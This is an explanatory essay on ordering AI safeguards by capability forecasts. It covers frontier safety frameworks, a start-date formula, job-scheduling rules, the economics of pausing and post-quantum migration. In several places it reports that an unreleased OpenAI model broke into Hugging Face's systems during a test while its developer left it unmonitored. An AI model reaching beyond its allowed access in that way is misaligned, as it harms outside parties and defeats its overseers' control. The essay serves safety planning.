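# Choosing Which AI Safeguards to Build First from Forecasts of Capability

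## How AI developers tie safeguards to capabilities

Companies that build the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, test them for abilities that could do great damage. A model might help someone make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer systems, or speed up AI research beyond what people can supervise. The companies also build safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from these abilities, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or encrypting the file that holds it. Safeguards take engineers, computing power and time, and neither companies nor governments have enough of these to build them all at once, so they have to choose an order.

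One way to choose which safeguards to build first is to start with those that address the greatest dangers from today's models. Another is to forecast when each dangerous ability will appear and start early on the safeguards that take longest to build. Developers have mostly explained their thinking on this in documents called frontier safety frameworks, which mix the two approaches.

### Frontier safety frameworks and the if-then commitment

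A frontier safety framework is a company's published account of which AI abilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them, and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, building on a proposal from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI (2023), the maker of ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The companies wrote these documents voluntarily. Some legal requirements have since followed, and OpenAI published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet those in California and the European Union.

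The core of such a framework is the if-then commitment: if a model reaches a stated capability, a named safeguard must be in place, or work stops. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies' policies share a commitment to halt development when dangerous capabilities arrive before their safeguards. An if-then commitment needs a capability threshold, a written description of the capabilities that would make stronger safeguards mandatory.

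The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which was rewritten in 2026, ties safeguards to capability thresholds. For example, a model reaches one threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic must then meet a deployment standard, which requires safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and a security standard, which requires protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) against attackers other than states.

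Anthropic first checks whether a model is notably more capable than the last one it fully assessed, meaning that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) has risen fourfold or that six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques have accumulated. If so, Anthropic runs a full assessment, in which it has to show that the model falls well short of the threshold. If it cannot show this, it acts as though the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI says it has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

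Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and runs "early warning evaluations" designed to flag a model before it reaches one. OpenAI uses the word "critical" more narrowly.

It is disputed how binding these commitments are. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends which safeguards suffice, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI sets no numerical threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, judged the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor but objected that it gives no level of assurance for its safeguards and so "isn't much of a commitment". That seems a fair reading. A rule that states precisely when safeguards are needed, but only loosely how good they must be, still gives a developer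 a reason to start work on them, though it gives outsiders little to hold the developer to.

### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three categories. Both thresholds concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High capability could amplify existing pathways to such harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented pathways.

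| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or carries out the whole making of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes new attack strategies from a high-level goal |
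| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Automates AI research fully, for instance by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds require safeguards at different stages. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model and must apply suitable security controls while developing it. For a Critical model, it must also have safeguards against the danger during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

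In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet decided what a Critical standard would contain. Its rule in all three categories was to halt further development until it had specified one, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. The rule first applied to a real case on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI introduced stricter security controls and paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place. Read strictly, the 2025 wording might have required a full halt, although OpenAI had at that point made no firm finding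 that Astra was Critical. Eleven days after its announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company would revise the framework.

### Ranking by current risk and ranking by forecast

Suppose a hypothetical developer has one safety team and two dangers to guard against. Today's models already write fairly convincing scam messages but are improving slowly, and forecasters expect serious danger in thirty months. A filter would take six months to build. The same models are poor at breaking into well-defended networks but are improving fast, and forecasters expect serious danger in fifteen months. The safeguard, a set of isolated environments with monitoring, would take twelve months to build.

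If the team ranks safeguards by current risk, it addresses scams first, finishing the filter in month six and the isolated environments in month eighteen, three months after the hacking danger arrives. If it ranks them by forecast, it addresses hacking first, finishing the environments in month twelve and the filter in month eighteen, each before the danger it guards against becomes serious. But ordinary scams that the filter would have stopped then continue for another year. And if the forecast is wrong and the hacking skill takes five years to appear, the team will have spent a year on environments nobody needed yet while people kept losing money.

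The main argument for acting on current risk is that early safeguards use resources for as long as they run, while the danger they protect against may never come. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it introduced in 2026 requires extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to produce output (inference compute). Early safeguards may also be the wrong ones. Anthropic chose to revise its safeguards step by step partly because it could not anticipate which measures would suit models far beyond the current frontier. It also argued for reserving the strictest safeguards for the models that pose the greatest risk, so that other models could be developed with less hindrance.

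Anthropic applied this reasoning to hacking. In May 2025 it put cyber operations on a list of capabilities to investigate but set no threshold for them. One reason was that later evidence might show stronger safeguards were unnecessary, for example if defenders could use the same skills. This position was defensible at the time, but less than fifteen months later OpenAI could not rule out that one of its models had Critical hacking ability.

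One argument for acting on forecasts is that safeguards take a long time to build. A developer that begins only when the danger is measurable may need another year to finish them, and must meanwhile either run the risk or stop work. Current risk is also hard to measure. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of the same model. In the summer of 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had not monitored the model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. Acting on current risk therefore also requires predicting what the model now in training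 will be able to do.

OpenAI's documents lean towards forecasting, though less firmly in the later version. In December 2023, OpenAI promised to forecast how risks would develop, "so that we can develop lead times on safety and security measures". Lead time here is the calendar time from deciding to build a safeguard until it works. OpenAI gave hardening its security as an example of work that needs a long lead time. It also planned research into how dangerous capabilities grow with scale, and assigned its Preparedness team to forecast changes in risk and report every month. Several duties applied once a model reached a certain risk level or OpenAI forecast that it would.

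The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concentrates on "the safeguards we expect will be needed for future models". In it, OpenAI committed to start work on safeguards once a system "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", without waiting for a formal finding. This is also a forecast, but about a particular system. If a system first looks likely to cross a threshold late in its training, the developer may have only weeks to prepare safeguards. That is enough time to extend an existing monitor but far too little to rebuild a data centre's security. OpenAI decides to track a capability if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These five criteria don't include how soon the capability will arrive or how long its safeguard will take to build.

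Two thresholds do account for lead time. OpenAI explains its High threshold for self-improvement partly as a milestone by which it must have made significant progress on the large investments that the Critical threshold will require. Anthropic chose an earlier checkpoint for automated research, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, and aimed to be at or near its stronger security standard by the time a model reached it. Such a checkpoint is a warning threshold, a test score set below the dangerous level so that developers have time to prepare after a model crosses it.

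### Arrival, release and spread

Forecasters can predict three different dates for a dangerous capability. The arrival date is when any developer's model, released or not, first has the capability. The release date is when a developer first lets customers use such a model. The spread date, which is later still, is when almost anyone can use the capability, for instance by downloading a model and running it themselves.

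Astra shows the gap between a capability's arrival and its release. OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability in early August 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model met the threshold when it went on general release on September 3. The capability had therefore arrived at least four weeks before the public could use the model. OpenAI had also said on September 1 that it would open advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers first and to more defenders afterwards. This is managed access, in which a developer gives a capable model to vetted users, usually defenders, before others.

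No one can tell from a company's schedule when a capability will spread, because that depends on the company's competitors. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI expects that frontier hacking ability will not stay with a few leading American laboratories for long. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the time before it spreads a "defender's window", in which defenders can find and repair weaknesses before attackers everywhere have the same tools.

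Different safeguards have different deadlines. A filter on customers' requests has to work by the model's release, though a developer that is running late can postpone it. Isolation and monitoring inside the company have to work by the time the capability arrives, since a model in testing can already do damage, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The world's software has to be repaired before the capability spreads, or earlier if a capable attacker gets hold of a model sooner. Once the capability spreads, a single developer can also achieve less. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if it publicly acknowledges the change, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and remains more protective than the competitor.

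### Kinds of safeguard

OpenAI has sorted its safeguards by function, into monitoring, alignment and security. Its more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sorts them by the stage a model has reached, from research through internal use to public release. Sorting them by what has to change is more useful for scheduling, because that largely determines who must do the work.

Developers build some safeguards into the model itself. They train it to refuse harmful requests, filter dangerous knowledge out of its training data, or train it to stay within its instructions when nobody is watching. The timing of these safeguards depends on the schedule of training runs, so a known technique can be ready within one training cycle. Developers can't reliably predict when a technique that still needs research will be ready.

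Other safeguards operate outside the model, including classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitors that watch what the model does, sandboxes that cut it off from the internet, and identity checks on users. Engineers can add these without retraining the model. Moving existing work onto the new systems is often the slow part, and in August 2026 OpenAI still had a significant number of Astra workloads paused while it made that move.

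Safeguards for model weights include encrypting them, strictly limiting which staff can access them, and isolating the networks that store them. These safeguards take longer to put in place because they require changes to hardware, buildings, suppliers and researchers' daily habits.

The slowest safeguards are usually those in society, such as repaired software, replaced encryption and vaccine stocks, because thousands of organisations have to act and no AI developer controls their budgets. These safeguards are a small part of OpenAI's 2025 framework. For hacking, OpenAI commits to contributing to better defensive tools and policies at the High threshold. For biology, it commits to contributing to pandemic preparedness only at the Critical threshold, where it must also halt development. A company that waited for that threshold would begin its share of the slowest work after the danger had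 arrived.

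## How to work out which safeguard must start first

A developer that ranks its safeguards by forecast needs a latest start date for each one, which is the last day work can begin for the safeguard to be ready when needed. The date depends on when the dangerous capability is likely to arrive and how long the safeguard takes to build. It also depends on how the cost of running the safeguard compares with the harm it prevents, because running a costly safeguard years before it is needed is wasteful.

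### The start-date formula

Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive T months from today, where T is unknown. A forecaster can describe the uncertainty with a function F, where F(t) is the probability that the capability has arrived by month t. For example, F(12) = 0.3 means there is a 30% chance that it arrives within a year. Running the safeguard uses computing power, blocks legitimate use and slows research, and c is the total monthly loss from these effects. In each month when the capability exists and the safeguard is not running, the expected harm is h, which is the chance of a disaster that month multiplied by the damage, whoever suffers it. Assume h is larger than c, since otherwise the safeguard would not be worth running.

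The developer picks a ready date r, on which the safeguard starts working, and wants the lowest total cost up to some horizon H, say five years away. Running costs from r to H come to c(H − r). If the capability arrives before r, there are also r − T months of harm. The expected total is therefore

c(H − r) + h · E[max(r − T, 0)]

where E stands for the average over all possible arrival times, and max(r − T, 0) is the number of unprotected months.

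Now suppose the developer moves the ready date back by one month. It certainly saves c. It also adds a month of harm, but only if the capability has already arrived, which has probability F(r), so the expected extra harm is h · F(r). While F(r) is small, waiting is cheaper. As time passes F(r) rises, and eventually the extra harm exceeds the saving. The total is lowest where the two are equal:

F(r) = c/h

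The derivative of the total with respect to r is −c + h · F(r), which changes from negative to positive where F(r) = c/h. So if a safeguard's running cost is a fifth of the harm it prevents, it should be working by the date when there is a one-in-five chance that the capability has arrived. This date does not depend on the horizon, or on the cost of building, which the developer pays whichever date it picks. The cost of building still affects whether the safeguard is worth building at all.

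If the safeguard has a lead time of L months, its latest start date is r − L. If this number is negative, work should already have begun. T should be the date when the harm can start, whether that is when the capability arrives, is released or spreads. Cryptographers use a similar but simpler calculation, Mosca's inequality, to decide when to replace encryption.

Choosing when to start a safeguard resembles the newsvendor problem in economics, in which a seller must order stock before knowing the demand. *Multi-period Newsvendor Model* (2026) describes the problem as a balance between profits lost to shortages and the cost of holding too much. The online guide *newsvendor problem* traces it to Edgeworth's 1888 work on banknote reserves. In the standard solution, the seller orders enough to meet demand with a probability equal to the unit cost of a shortage divided by the sum of the unit costs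 of shortage and excess. Starting a safeguard a month too early costs c, and starting it a month too late costs h − c, because the developer saves that month's running cost. Dividing c by the sum of the two gives c/h again.

The formula also shows when a common piece of advice applies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that policies on dangerous capabilities assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared is far worse than building evaluation infrastructure too soon. This is right for safeguards that impose little burden. If c/h is 0.1, a developer should plan for a date that has only a 10% chance of being too late. But if a safeguard blocks so much legitimate work that c/h is 0.7, the best date to have it ready is after the median forecast.

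### A near danger and a distant one

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer needs two safeguards. The first is a request filter against a capability that is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 12 months. The filter takes 3 months to build, and running it costs 20% of the harm it prevents. The second is a secure data centre to protect models with a capability that is equally likely to arrive at any time between months 12 and 36. The data centre takes 36 months to build, and running it costs 30% of the harm it prevents.

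For the filter, F(r) = r/12, which reaches 0.2 at month 2.4. For the data centre, F(r) = (r − 12)/24, which reaches 0.3 at month 19.2.

| | Request filter | Secure data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Capability arrives | Months 0 to 12 | Months 12 to 36 |
| c/h | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Ready date r | Month 2.4 | Month 19.2 |
| Lead time L | 3 months | 36 months |
| Latest start date | 0.6 months ago | 16.8 months ago |

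The data centre is almost a year and a half late, and the filter is about two and a half weeks late. A ranking by current risk would still put the filter first, because it guards against something that could happen tomorrow, while the data centre guards against something at least a year away.

Delaying the data centre is also more harmful than delaying the filter. If work on both starts today, the filter will be ready in month 3, and delaying it by another month would add about 0.09 of a month's harm, after subtracting the running cost saved. The data centre will be ready in month 36, when the capability is certain to have arrived, so another month's delay would add 0.7 of a month's harm. If the two dangers are equally harmful per month, delaying the data centre is between seven and eight times as harmful.

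### When one team has to build everything

So far each safeguard has had its own team. If a single team has to build them one after another, it should work in order of the dates by which they must be ready, however long each takes, to keep the worst overrun as short as possible. Starting with the safeguard whose latest start date comes first can make the worst overrun much longer. Suppose a monitor takes 2 months and must be ready by month 3, while an isolated network takes 12 months and must be ready by month 12. The latest start date is today for the network and month 1 for the monitor, but if the team builds the network first, the monitor will be 11 months late. If it builds the monitor first, the monitor will be on time and the network only 2 months late.

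Often, though, the danger is already here, and each month of delay does harm from the start. The rule for this case, which W. E. Smith published in 1956, is to divide the harm from a month's delay in each job by the job's duration, then do the jobs in order from the highest ratio to the lowest.

Comparing two neighbouring jobs, A and B, shows why this works. If A goes first, B's wait adds B's delay cost multiplied by A's duration. If B goes first, A's wait adds A's delay cost multiplied by B's duration. The first amount is smaller when A has the higher ratio of delay cost to duration, so A should go first in that case. Swapping the two doesn't affect the jobs before and after them, so a team can improve any schedule that breaks the rule by swapping neighbours until the ratios run from highest to lowest.

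Here is another invented example, with costs in arbitrary units.

| Safeguard | Team-months | Cost of a month's delay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Monitor | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Isolated network | 12 | 12 | 1 |

Smith's rule puts the monitor first, then the identity check, then the network. They finish in months 3, 4 and 16, and the total loss from delay is 9 × 3 + 2 × 4 + 12 × 16 = 227. A team that started with the safeguard with the highest monthly loss from delay would build the network, then the monitor, then the identity check. These would finish in months 12, 15 and 16, for a total loss of 311. The total is higher because building the network first delays each of the other two by a year.

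A second team can start the network today and finish it in month 12 while the first team builds the monitor and the identity check, which lowers the cost to 179. A third team would lower it only to 173. So a long lead time is a good reason to start a job early only if the other jobs don't have to wait for it.

A safeguard's lead time can also be longer than the time the team spends on it. Much of the time needed to secure a data centre is spent waiting for suppliers and builders. Suppose the isolated network needs only one month from the team, to draw up plans and place orders, and then 11 months from contractors. Its ratio rises from 1 to 12, so it should go first. With the same single team, the three safeguards then finish in months 12, 4 and 5, and the total cost is 190. A team with long jobs should therefore look for the parts that it can order now and leave to others.

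The harm from delaying a safeguard is close to zero while a capability is remote and rises as its arrival becomes likely, whereas Smith's rule assumes it is constant. *Minimization of Time-Varying Costs in Single-Machine Scheduling* extends the rule to some cases where the harm changes over time. *Elements of Scheduling* (Lawler, Queyranne, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) covers the case in which some jobs must come before others. This is common in security work, where a monitor may be useless until someone has built the logging system that feeds it. A job with little value of its own can therefore belong first because other jobs depend on it.

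### Building early and switching on late

A developer can finish some safeguards and leave them off until they are needed. It might train and test a classifier without applying it to customers, or prepare strict access rules without yet imposing them on researchers. Suppose that keeping a finished safeguard on standby costs s a month, much less than c, and that the developer switches it on when the capability arrives. Having it ready a month earlier costs s if the capability has not arrived, and saves h − c if it has. Setting these against each other gives

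F(r) = s/(h − c + s)

For the secure data centre, c was 0.3 of h. If keeping it on standby costs a tenth of that, F(r) is about 0.04 and the ready date moves from month 19.2 to month 13. The developer should therefore finish the data centre about six months sooner, even though the average switchover will come later than before, in month 24.

This only works if someone notices that the capability has arrived. If switching on the safeguard takes time, the developer also needs a warning threshold. The Hugging Face break-in shows how detection can fail, since OpenAI had underestimated its model. A developer that doubts its own tests should use the original formula, which does not require anyone to detect the arrival.

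Governments can prepare in the same way. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that the US government could already make companies slow down with little preparation, but that more preparation would make this cheaper and more effective. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement on automated AI research. Both governments could decide later whether they want such an agreement.

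A safeguard that protects against several capabilities should be ready sooner than one that protects against a single capability. The developer adds up the expected harm from each capability, and the best ready date is when the sum of h · F(r) over all of them equals c. If the secure data centre also protects against a second capability with the same arrival forecast and half the harm, its best ready date moves from month 19.2 to month 16.8. When safeguards compete for one team, those that cover several capabilities move up the order because delaying them adds more expected harm.

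### The price of a pause

A developer that is late with a safeguard can slow or pause its own work to make the dangerous capability arrive later. The loss from each month of lateness is then either the harm h or the loss from a month's pause, whichever is smaller. If the loss from a pause is half the harm, the secure data centre's ready date moves from month 19.2 to month 26.4, and the data centre is 9.6 months overdue instead of 16.8. This applies only if the developer really would pause, and only to dangers from its own models, since a competitor's models would keep improving.

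How long a pause delays dangerous capabilities depends on which work stops. Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) reports estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Postponing a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. If a company instead waited 14 days before letting any new model help with AI research, and did so throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

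The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, worked out when a pause in development is worthwhile. In Gan's analysis, safety research during a pause reduces the risk from every later AI model, but the model already in use remains dangerous. The value of a month's pause is therefore the rate at which researchers learn multiplied by the risk from later models, minus the risk from the current model during that month.

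Gan's example uses the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than measurements. In it, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, and the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development continues at full speed. A 12-month pause at the start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety research, cuts this to 15%. A month of pause usually reduces risk more if it comes early. By about month 16, a pause would raise the risk, because the model in use is already very dangerous and little development remains to be made safer. Pausing later is better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early lessons go out of date. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to pause is just after month 9.

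Gan also found a minimum lead time for safety research. Researchers must cut the risk of the last and most dangerous model by a factor of about 57 to keep it under a fixed monthly limit. This takes at least 17.2 months, even with all of the company's computing power. They have 30 months, counting 18 months of development and a permitted delay of a year, which is enough. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no schedule meets both the risk limit and the deadline.

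Customers bear much of the burden. In Gan's example, they lose between 4.1% and 13% of the value of AI services over five years, depending on how sure the regulator can be that safety research is productive. Most of the loss comes early. The plan with the smaller loss removes about half of the first two years' services, and the plan with the larger loss removes all of them. A company under commercial pressure might find that hard to accept, even if it agreed with the five-year figure.

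Developers disagree with some of their critics about how long a pause would have to be. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China allows, and so would probably need an international agreement.

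Amodei also thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. If so, some safeguards have an earliest start date as well as a latest one. When the earliest date comes after the latest, the safeguard will be late however well a developer plans, and the developer can avoid the danger only by slowing down.

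### Safety costs that change with capability

The formula treats the running cost as constant, but safety may be much more expensive at some stages of AI development than at others. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) describes this variation with a function that gives the safety tax needed to stay safe at each level of capability. The safety tax is spending on safety as a proportion of spending on capability, so at a tax of 10%, a developer spends one dollar on safety for every ten it spends on making models more capable.

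Some problems need to be solved only once. Builders who learn to use fire-resistant materials can keep using them, even in much larger buildings. Other problems, such as computer security, need ongoing work because each new system opens new ways to attack. Most require solving a hard problem first and then doing a smaller amount of work indefinitely.

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to start low, since weak technologies need little protection, then rise to a peak and settle at a lower level once most of the research is finished. How hard the tax is to meet depends mainly on how high the peak is, but also on how suddenly it comes, how long it lasts, and how high the permanent level is. Cotton-Barratt thinks the peak for AI will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

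After a large jump in capability, nearly all additional work might need to go into safety for a while, and a developer with few safety researchers could not hire and train enough of them in time. It can reduce this peak in safety work by doing some of the research earlier. A second paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), supports this with a model of how a company should divide its computing power. Safety knowledge gained early protects more of the development still to come, so the company should move relatively more computing power from customers to safety research at the start. In the main example, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and customers lose about two months' worth of services.

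The safety tax is harder to bear in a race. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a model in which each competitor divides its spending between safety, which makes a disaster less likely, and performance, which helps it to win. A developer that spends more on safety therefore falls behind. This part of c is easy to overlook because it isn't recorded as an expense.

### How much errors in the estimates matter

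Nobody can measure h for a disaster that has never happened. Gan cites estimates of AI catastrophe of 75% in the AI Futures Project's example, 25% from a forecasting group, and medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. These cover different events and periods, but they show how widely informed people disagree. The AI Futures Project proposes having independent assessors estimate the risk and combining their answers, but acknowledges that companies would press the assessors to find their AI safe.

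Suppose experts disagree about h by a factor of fifteen, so that c/h could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.75. Work on the filter should then either have begun 2.4 months ago or can wait another 6 months, so the experts disagree about whether to start now. Work on the secure data centre should have begun either 22.8 or 6 months ago, so the developer should start it today in both cases. When a safeguard takes long enough to build, the developer can decide to start even if the estimates of harm are very poor. The exception is when some experts think h is smaller than c, because they would not run the safeguard at all.

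Forecasters also disagree about when a capability will arrive, and a developer should combine their forecasts by averaging the probabilities rather than the dates. Suppose one forecaster expects the capability between months 12 and 36, and another, equally credible, expects it between months 48 and 96. With c/h at 0.3, their separate ready dates are months 19.2 and 62.4, which average to month 40.8. The average of their probabilities reaches 30% at month 26.4, more than a year earlier. By month 40.8, there is an even chance that the capability has been around for several months.

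The lead time is uncertain too, and better coding models could shorten it for safeguards that consist mostly of software. Waiting for those models brings the finishing date forward only if the lead time falls by more than a month for every month of waiting. A project that would take 12 months if it began today, but 6 months if it began four months from now, should wait because it would finish two months sooner. The lead time for a new building or a change of supplier will rarely fall that fast, so developers should begin with physical and organisational work and postpone the programming.

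### When the harm falls on others

Even with perfect estimates, a developer may choose the wrong date because it bears all of c but only part of h. If the developer of the request filter would bear a quarter of the harm and counted only that share, it would calculate c/h as 0.8 when the true figure is 0.2. It would then start work in 6.6 months, when it should have started 0.6 months ago. If it would bear less than a fifth of the harm, it would never switch the filter on. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Yonathan Arbel, 2025) describes this as a gap in which companies collect the rewards of AI while society bears the risks.

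Amodei believes competition can close some of the gap. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, other companies become more interested in adopting it. Amodei also says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic does this only some of the time.

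Governments can change the calculation more reliably. Arbel proposes tax credits for safety research and penalties for companies that don't comply. The credits would lower the developer's cost of safety, and the penalties would make the developer pay for more of the harm. Courts can do something similar by making companies pay for damage they cause through carelessness. Amodei supports this but says liability is not enough by itself, and Mowshowitz, who quotes the passage, agrees. One reason is that a company cannot pay more than it owns, so once damages exceed that amount, a larger disaster costs it nothing extra.

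Compulsory insurance would partly solve this. *Owen Cotton-Barratt on why daring scientists should have to get liability insurance* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) discusses the idea for researchers who create dangerous viruses, who risk hundreds of millions of lives besides their own. An insurer would charge the researcher for the risk to everyone from the day the work began, which would give the researcher a reason to build safeguards before anything goes wrong. The premium would still depend on someone's estimate of h.

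## Post-quantum encryption, a migration scheduled by forecast

Governments and technology companies have spent about a decade preparing to replace much of the world's encryption. They started early because of a forecast that quantum computers will be able to break it, although nobody is known to have built one that can.

The part they are replacing, public-key cryptography, lets two computers that have never shared a secret agree on a key for scrambling their messages, which cryptographers call key establishment. It also provides digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message or wrote a program. Web browsers, banks and software updates depend on both. The most common methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, are secure only while certain mathematical problems remain too hard to solve. RSA would fail, for example, if someone could quickly find the prime factors of a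 very large number.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could do this. Quantum computers calculate with qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1, and breaking real keys would take a far larger and more reliable machine than any that existed then. Longer keys would protect symmetric encryption, in which both sides already share a key, but *Cybersecurity in the Quantum World* (Mosca, 2015) explains that they would not protect RSA or elliptic curves. The task is therefore to replace the public-key methods with post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that no one knows how to solve quickly, even with a quantum computer.

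The migration is urgent because spies can copy encrypted messages now, store them, and read them once they have a quantum computer that can break the encryption. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) call this "harvest now, decrypt later" in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a report for NIST, the US agency that sets encryption standards for the federal government. They give government secrets and medical records as examples of data at risk.

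Signatures can usually wait longer than encryption, because a signature has to be secure only when someone checks it. A spy who learns to forge a login in 2036 cannot use it to get into a system in 2026. The exception is equipment whose signature-checking code nobody can update after it leaves the factory. If such a device will still be in use when a quantum computer can forge today's signatures, its maker has to build in the new method from the start.

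### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, turned this reasoning into a rule at a workshop in 2013. Let x be the number of years that information must stay secret, y the number of years migration takes, and z the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. If

x + y > z

then the migration is already late.

Suppose a hospital must keep its records confidential for 10 years, needs 5 years to migrate, and expects a quantum computer able to break its current encryption to arrive in 12 years. Since 10 + 5 exceeds 12 by 3, the hospital should have started migrating three years ago. If it starts today, it will finish in year 5, and everything it sends between years 2 and 5 will be at risk. For example, a record sent in year 4 has to stay secret until year 14, but anyone who copied it can read it from year 12. A record sent in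 year 1 will be safe, because it has to stay secret only until year 11.

For signatures, x is close to zero, so the test is whether y exceeds z, which slides from CryptoExperts (2016) define as the time until someone builds a large quantum computer or makes "any other relevant advance". If y exceeds z, the slides describe the result as the collapse of computer systems, because logins and updates would still depend on signatures that an attacker could forge.

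Mosca's z − x corresponds to the ready date in the start-date formula, and y to the lead time. Mosca leaves out running costs and treats z as a single known number, but forecasters can give only probabilities for z, and these have changed a good deal.

### Deadlines and forecasts from 2015 to 2026

The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive networks and breaks foreign codes, announced plans in August 2015 to move to quantum-resistant methods. The security expert Bruce Schneier had thought that practical quantum computers were 30 to 40 years away. In *NSA Plans for a Post-Quantum World*, Schneier (2015) dropped that estimate and deferred to the NSA, which was acting as though the computers would come much sooner. He advised everyone else to migrate within about a decade.

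At that point there was no agreed replacement. NIST opened a public competition in December 2016, in which cryptographers submitted methods and tried to break one another's. NIST published the first three standards in August 2024.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2015 | The NSA announces its plan to move |
| December 2016 | NIST opens its competition |
| May 2022 | The White House sets a target of 2035 for federal systems |
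| August 2024 | NIST publishes three standards |
| November 2024 | NIST proposes retirement dates for the old methods |
| June 2026 | The president sets earlier deadlines for the most important federal systems |
| January 2027 | New equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods |

In November 2024, NIST proposed deprecating RSA and elliptic-curve signatures by 2030 and disallowing them by 2035, according to the summary in *NIST's Urgent Call* (Mabey, 2024). An organisation may keep using a deprecated method if it accepts the risk, but NIST no longer approves a disallowed one.

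These dates allow for a long lead time. Moody and colleagues estimate that a published standard can take 10 to 20 years to reach full use, because suppliers have to build the new method into products, which customers then have to buy and fit into their systems. Counting from 2024, full use would come between 2034 and 2044, which is 18 to 28 years after the competition began.

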